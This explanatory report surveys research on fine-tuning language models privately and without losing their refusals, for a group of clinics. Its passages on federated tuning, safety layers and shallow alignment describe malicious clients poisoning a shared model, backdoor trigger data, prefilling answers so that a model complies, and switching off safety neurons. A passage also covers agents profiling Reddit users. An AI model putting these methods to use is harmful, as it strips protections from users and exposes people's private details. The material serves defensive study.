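Earlier versions of the method lost accuracy because limiting the size of the numbers distorted them, sometimes so badly that the model moved the wrong way. Bao and colleagues try many random directions for each example and combine the results before limiting their size. With 256 directions, RoBERTa reached 78.2% on MNLI with ε at 6 and 75.0% with ε at 2, up from 67.4% and 62.7% with the earlier version. Ordinary training without privacy reached 81.4%. They used only 1,536 training examples, which makes the results more relevant to small organisations. The method used 3 gigabytes of memory, about a quarter of what a standard private method needed. With 64 directions, it took two to three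 times as much computation as the earlier version.

The new method also beat the standard private one by about two points in these tests, but this lead is less certain because the hardware alone can make a larger difference. In the *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, a guide to repeating the experiments, Bao and colleagues report that the same MNLI run gives about 74% on two types of graphics processor and about 71% on a third.

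### Hiding people's preferences during alignment

Private training can also be part of alignment. Developers often show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to favour the chosen one. A common way to do this is direct preference optimization (DPO). The choices can be sensitive, for example when they reveal someone's political or religious views. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which Li co-authored, protects the choice but not the prompt or the answers.

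In ordinary DPO, each comparison pushes the model towards the preferred answer with a strength between 0 and 1. The push is weaker if the model already favours that answer. The private version randomises the direction of the push. Suppose the strength is 0.5 and ε is 1. The program then has a 73% chance of pushing the model towards the preferred answer with a strength of 1.08. Otherwise it pushes equally hard towards the other answer. The average push is still 0.5 towards the preferred answer, so over many comparisons the model learns to favour the answers people chose. If the person had chosen the other answer, the same two pushes would have been possible with the odds reversed, so nobody can be sure of the choice from the push.

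The researchers also had to change the step before DPO. Developers usually train the model on only the preferred answers in this step, but that would reveal which answers were preferred, so the researchers trained it on both answers equally.

They tested the method on Anthropic's public collection of comparisons, in which people judged how helpful and harmless answers were. With ε at 1, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model favoured the human choice in 63.6% of new comparisons, compared with 64.8% without privacy. With ε at 0.5, the figure was 59.4%. DP-SGD reached only 55% even with ε at 16, but its guarantee is different because it also protects the text.

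This kind of privacy seems to do little harm to alignment training. But the scores don't separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so the model could have become worse at refusing harmful requests without it showing. The clinics could use the method if staff chose between answers to invented letters. If the letters were real, the clinics would need to protect the text too. The guarantee covers each choice separately, so a nurse who makes a thousand choices might still reveal a general pattern. Jiang and colleagues leave the protection of whole users to future work.

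### Private facts that were never in the training data

All these methods limit what a model reveals about its training data, but a model can also work out private facts from text it is given later. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du and colleagues (2025), including Yaliang Li, had a group of AI agents read the public posts of 250 pseudonymous Reddit users. The agents collected an average of 86 personal attributes per user, such as occupation, health conditions and relationships. They worked over 120 times faster than human profilers, at a fiftieth of the cost.

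Many of the clues were indirect. One user wondered about fitting into a small sports car, which hinted at the user's height. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferences by hand and agreed with all those in which the agents had expressed high confidence. The researchers didn't know who the users were, so their agreement shows that the inferences were reasonable, not that they were true.

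Differential privacy during training would not have helped these users, because the agents could read the posts directly. A clinic's model could similarly infer a pregnancy or a drinking problem from a new letter, however carefully the clinic had protected the old ones. A model that refuses to compile profiles of people could help, as could limits on what staff can ask it to do.

### When nobody can inspect the data

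A developer who has all the training data in one place can search it for harmful examples. In federated learning, the server never sees the data, which is why the clients agreed to take part. If one client trains on harmful examples, by accident or on purpose, the server averages the effect into the shared adapter and sends it to every client.

Stronger privacy can make harmful updates harder to detect. Some federated systems encrypt the updates, and the server can then compute only their sum, so it can't identify which client sent a suspicious one. Noise added for privacy also makes unusual updates harder to recognise. Differential privacy limits the influence of any one harmful record, but the limit weakens with each additional one, and a client may have thousands.

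In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) found that malicious clients who trained on harmful examples lowered the model's safety rate, the share of harmful requests it handled safely, by as much as 70%. Existing defences, which mostly work by detecting updates that differ from the rest, recovered at most 4 percentage points. A likely reason is that learning to answer harmful questions produces updates much like those from learning to answer any other questions.

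They had much more success repairing the model afterwards. In their method, the server automatically generates examples of safe behaviour and fine-tunes the combined model on them, which raised the safety rate by up to 69 points. The server doesn't need to see anyone's records, so the method avoids much of the conflict with privacy. However, clients must trust whoever runs the server, and a client who wants a harmful model can still alter their own copy.

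In *Towards Responsible Federated Large Language Models*, Noh and Baek (2025) combined two existing safety methods with federated training. One is a filter that removes harmful examples from the clients' data. The other is constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the improved versions. The two methods improved safety by more than 20% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. In a federation, however, the filter has to run on the clients' machines, so it can catch an honest client's mistake but a malicious client can turn it off.

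The clinics mostly have to worry about mistakes, since they know each other. They can agree on one Data-Juicer recipe and each run it locally, because the recipe is a file of settings and contains no patient records. They can also test the combined model with the same harmful questions every few rounds. If it starts to answer them, the server can average the adapters again, leaving out one clinic at a time, to find which clinic's absence restores the refusals. With three clinics this would take only a few extra tests, but the server would need access to each clinic's separate adapter, so the clinics would have to give up encrypted averaging.

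## Keeping refusals intact while customising a model

The clinics can screen their letters and test the shared model as they train it, but ordinary fine-tuning may still change the weights that refusals depend on. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Shen Li, Liuyi Yao, Lan Zhang and Yaliang Li concluded that aligned models separate harmful from harmless requests in a block of adjacent middle layers, which they call safety layers. Their method, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), keeps that block's weights fixed and trains the rest.

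### Finding the layers

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, has 32 layers. Each layer represents the text as vectors, or long lists of numbers. The model generates the first word of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt, which by then carries information from the whole question.

The researchers compared these vectors for pairs of questions, using cosine similarity:

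cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At every layer, the researchers averaged this value over pairs of harmless questions, and separately over pairs of one harmless and one harmful question. The two averages are almost the same in the early layers and diverge in the middle layers. For example, if harmless pairs averaged 0.9 at some layer and mixed pairs 0.8, the typical angles would be 26 and 37 degrees, a gap of 11 degrees.

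The pre-trained versions of the models showed no such gap, which suggests that alignment training creates it. The researchers couldn't check this for Phi-3 because Microsoft never released its pre-trained version.

The curves show only roughly where the block begins and ends. To locate it more exactly, the researchers multiplied the weights in a block by a number close to 1 and watched how the model's behaviour changed. When they multiplied layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3 by 1.2, the number of harmful questions it tended to answer fell from 29 to 9. Multiplying by a number below 1 made models less safe.

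They then used over-refusal as a more sensitive measure. They wrote 721 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process, and counted how many the model refused as they extended the strengthened block one layer at a time. If refusals rose, the new layer belonged to the block, but if they fell, the layer had diluted the effect and the block ended before it. The final ranges appear in Baek's slides presenting the paper to a university group, also titled *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*.

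| Model | Layers in total | Safety layers | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6 to 12 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 6 to 14 | 28% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6 to 11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11 to 15 | 16% |

The researchers call this a small set of layers, which is a stretch for Gemma, where it is a third of the model.

### Freezing them

In an ordinary training step, each weight w becomes w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the step size. SPPFT sets g to zero in the safety layers, so those weights don't change. In Llama-3, the other 25 layers are updated as usual. Skipping some of the updates also saves computation.

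Layers 1 to 5 still change when the block is frozen, so the block receives different inputs after training. The layers after the block can also learn to treat its output differently, so only an experiment can show whether refusals survive.

The researchers fine-tuned all four models on several kinds of data, once with SPPFT and once in full. The table gives the average rise in the harmful rate, in percentage points.

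| Fine-tuning data | Full fine-tuning | SPPFT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions and answers | 25.53 | 3.51 |
| Answers that always open by complying | 58.03 | 2.84 |
| Backdoor data | 57.93 | 4.42 |

Backdoor data trains a model to behave differently when a trigger phrase appears. On ordinary data like the clinics', SPPFT prevented about 86% of the damage. After fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, SPPFT again left a much lower harmful rate than full fine-tuning, according to Baek. The models learned their new tasks about equally well with either method.

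These differences are large, but the researchers judged refusal mainly by how an answer opens. This is a particular problem for the second row, because full fine-tuning on that data teaches a model to begin every answer by agreeing. A test based only on openings would count such an answer as harmful even if nothing useful followed, which may account for some of the 58-point rise.

There are other reasons for caution. Baek points out that the researchers tested few models, used their own small question set, and didn't try strong and varied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, none has more than 8 billion parameters, and none is from Alibaba. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the fine-tuning experiments or a test of SPPFT on a Qwen model. Unlike the four models, the clinics' candidate, Qwen4-35B-A3B,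 uses only a small part of its weights at a time.

The researchers used over-refusal to set the boundaries of the safety layers, so the layers they found are the ones that make a model wary of alarming words. Freezing those layers probably preserves that wariness too. A model that refuses to help a parent whose child has swallowed sleeping tablets may still refuse after SPPFT.

### Whether refusals have a location

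Other researchers have found the source of refusals in different layers. Zhao, Li and colleagues also use the term "safety layers" in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024), but place Llama-2's mostly among the early layers. LARF, a data-screening method from Li and colleagues, identified the 13th layer in Llama 3, which is at the edge of the block or just past it, depending on whether one counts from zero.

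Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched at a finer scale, for individual neurons, which are single rows or columns in the model's weight matrices. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, they switched neurons off and identified those that mattered for every harmful question they tried. Switching off these neurons, about 0.5% of the total in Llama-2, raised the model's average harmful score from 4.2% to 87.2% but barely changed its score on a general knowledge test (48.2% to 47.8%). Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

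Most of these neurons were in the parts of the model that relate words to one another. Safety broke down almost completely when the researchers switched off those neurons in the first 10 layers of Llama-2, or the first 16 of Llama-3. Those ranges overlap with the safety layers but start earlier, so SPPFT would leave some of the neurons free to change.

Protecting neurons hasn't solved the fine-tuning problem either. The same team strengthened only the safety neurons that a model doesn't use for general tasks, then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics. The strengthening lowered Llama-2's harmful score after fine-tuning from 41% to 26%, and a Mistral model's from 79% to 41%. These scores can't be compared directly with the SPPFT results because the tests were different. *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection*, a 2025 paper on editing safety neurons after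 fine-tuning, argues that methods working on whole layers are too coarse.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that safety has a separate place in a model. They examined defences that subtract a model's pre-trained weights from its aligned weights and treat the main directions of the difference as the directions of safety. One such method, AsFT, penalises fine-tuning that strays from these directions. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics, on harmful answers, and on a mixture with 20% harmful data.

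Removing those directions from what a model had learned from the mixture reduced both its harmfulness and its mathematical ability. If the directions were specific to safety, only harmfulness should have fallen. The weight changes from useful training also overlapped more with those from harmful training than the weight changes from alignment did. When the researchers repeated the analysis one layer at a time, they found no layer that separated safety from general learning.

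This counts against the idea that the safety layers handle only safety. It doesn't show that freezing them fails, because layers can be necessary for refusals and also have other functions. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping internal representations, but the averages they report come from layers 65% to 90% of the way through the model. In Llama-2, which both teams studied, the safety layers are earlier, between about 19% and 44% of the way through.

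Work on a larger model suggests that the cosine curves deserve less weight than the fine-tuning results. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports three separate directions related to refusal in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The direction that best distinguished refusals from other answers did not reliably control them. So a clear difference between two sets of vectors may not be what drives the behaviour.

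The clinics can test whether the choice of frozen layers matters without first settling where refusals come from. They could tune one copy of the model with the safety layers frozen and another with a different block of the same size frozen. If both copies keep their refusals equally well, the benefit comes from training fewer layers, and it matters little which ones are frozen.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

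Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied which part of an answer safety alignment affects, rather than which part of the model. They compared the token predictions of aligned models and their pre-trained versions on harmful answers. The predictions differed most for the first few tokens and much less after that. Alignment seems to teach a model to start with a refusal, and the model then keeps refusing because text that begins with "I cannot" rarely goes on to give instructions.

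Even in a model with no safety training, the first few words of an answer affect whether the rest is harmful. Pre-trained Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test questions. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. When they instead started an aligned model off with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, its chance of continuing harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%.

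This helps explain why fine-tuning does damage so fast. Training the aligned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples changed the first few tokens of its answers most, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The researchers propose a fine-tuning method that keeps those first tokens from changing much. They also recommend aligning models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that the model learns to recover.

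Their account is compatible with the existence of safety layers. The middle layers may recognise a harmful request while the model reads the prompt, and that recognition may mostly affect how the answer starts. If so, SPPFT can preserve the model's original, shallow refusals but has no obvious way to deepen them.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning can lead them to comply with requests they should refuse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that it also disrupts simple methods of steering refusals from inside the model.

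Some evidence suggests that the early recognition of harm survives in these models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that follows how a prompt's representation changes from layer to layer. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, the detector still distinguished harmful prompts before the model had written anything. This is about the closest available evidence for the clinics' model, but it concerns detecting harmful prompts, not protecting refusals during fine-tuning. The detector would also miss a request whose harm emerges only after several steps of reasoning.

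Yaliang Li's more recent work on refusals deals with reasoning models directly. Kang Zhou, Guanghao Zhou and colleagues (2026), including Li, introduced Intent–Risk–Decision (IRD), which trains a model to begin its reasoning by labelling the intent of the prompt, stating the risk and deciding whether to comply, in that order. It then reasons as it normally would. For the question about a fatal number of sleeping tablets, the model might label the intent as possible self-harm, note the risk to life, and decide to withhold the number and offer help.

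IRD reduced average harmfulness to between 1.2% and 7.4% across three reasoning models, with almost no loss of reasoning ability. It doesn't require anyone to write complete examples of safe reasoning or retrain the whole model. The evaluation also covered jailbreaks and over-refusal. However, IRD and SPPFT solve different problems. IRD makes a model safer to begin with, and it is unclear whether its fixed opening would survive fine-tuning on thousands of letters that lack it.

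The clinics could add such an opening to their training examples. In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models with structured opening sentences in none, some or all of the examples. The openings improved refusals and mathematical reasoning but sometimes made answers less factually precise, which is a serious problem in a letter about medicines.

### Whom SPPFT protects

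Li and the other safety-layers researchers had two kinds of user in mind. One is a well-meaning person or organisation that fine-tunes an open-weight model and doesn't want the model to lose its refusals by accident. The clinics are in this position. The other is a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. A customer may upload harmful data, by mistake or on purpose, but has no access to the weights, so the company can freeze the safety layers whatever the customer wants.

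SPPFT does nothing about someone who has the weights and wants the refusals gone, because that person can simply train every layer.

The clinics plan to train adapters, so they would freeze the block by attaching no adapter to its layers. All three would have to leave out the same layers, and the server can enforce this by discarding any update to them. A clinic with harmful data could still affect the other layers. A further repair is Safe Pruning LoRA (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which after training removes the adapter from layers where it weakens safety.

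Somebody first has to find the safety layers of the chosen Qwen model, because the ranges for Llama or Gemma won't carry over. This needs only some test questions and the ability to run the model many times. If that is too much work, the clinics can fine-tune normally and rely on testing, which they have to do anyway.

### Checks before and after tuning

The clinics should choose their test questions before training and keep them out of the training data. The 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, which cover 11 kinds of harm, are a reasonable general set. The clinics also need medical questions in pairs: a request for a fatal dose and a parent's question about an accidental dose, or a request to get opioids dishonestly and a question about running out of them on holiday. A third set, of invented but typical letters, would show whether the tuning improved the drafts.

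The clinics should run every test on the downloaded model first, then repeat it on the tuned model, using the system instructions and settings they will use in practice. Each question needs several attempts, because a model that refuses once may comply on the fifth try. Some attempts should force the answer to begin agreeably, to test whether the model still refuses after that. If patients write in several languages, the clinics should test in all of them. The safety neurons that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found for one language typically overlapped by less than 30% with those for another, so good results in English may not predict results in Vietnamese.

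The grader has to read each answer in full, and the model's reasoning too if staff will see it. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader, but a tuned model might repeat a patient's details in an answer, so the clinics should keep the grading on their own machines or do it by hand.

Small differences may be chance. If the original model answers six of the 330 harmful requests and the tuned one answers nine, the clinics can't conclude much without more attempts. A rise like SPPFT's average of 3.51 points would mean about 12 more harmful answers, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 330 questions, its true rate on similar questions could still be nearly 1%.

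The clinics should not release the tuned model if it fails even one of the most dangerous medical questions, for example by giving a fatal dose that the original withheld, even if its drafts are better elsewhere. They should also stop the release if harmful answers to the general set rise by more than they vary between repeated runs of the original, or if the tuned model refuses to help parents in an emergency whom the original would have helped. If the original also fails the fatal-dose question, fine-tuning isn't the cause, and the clinics need a different model.
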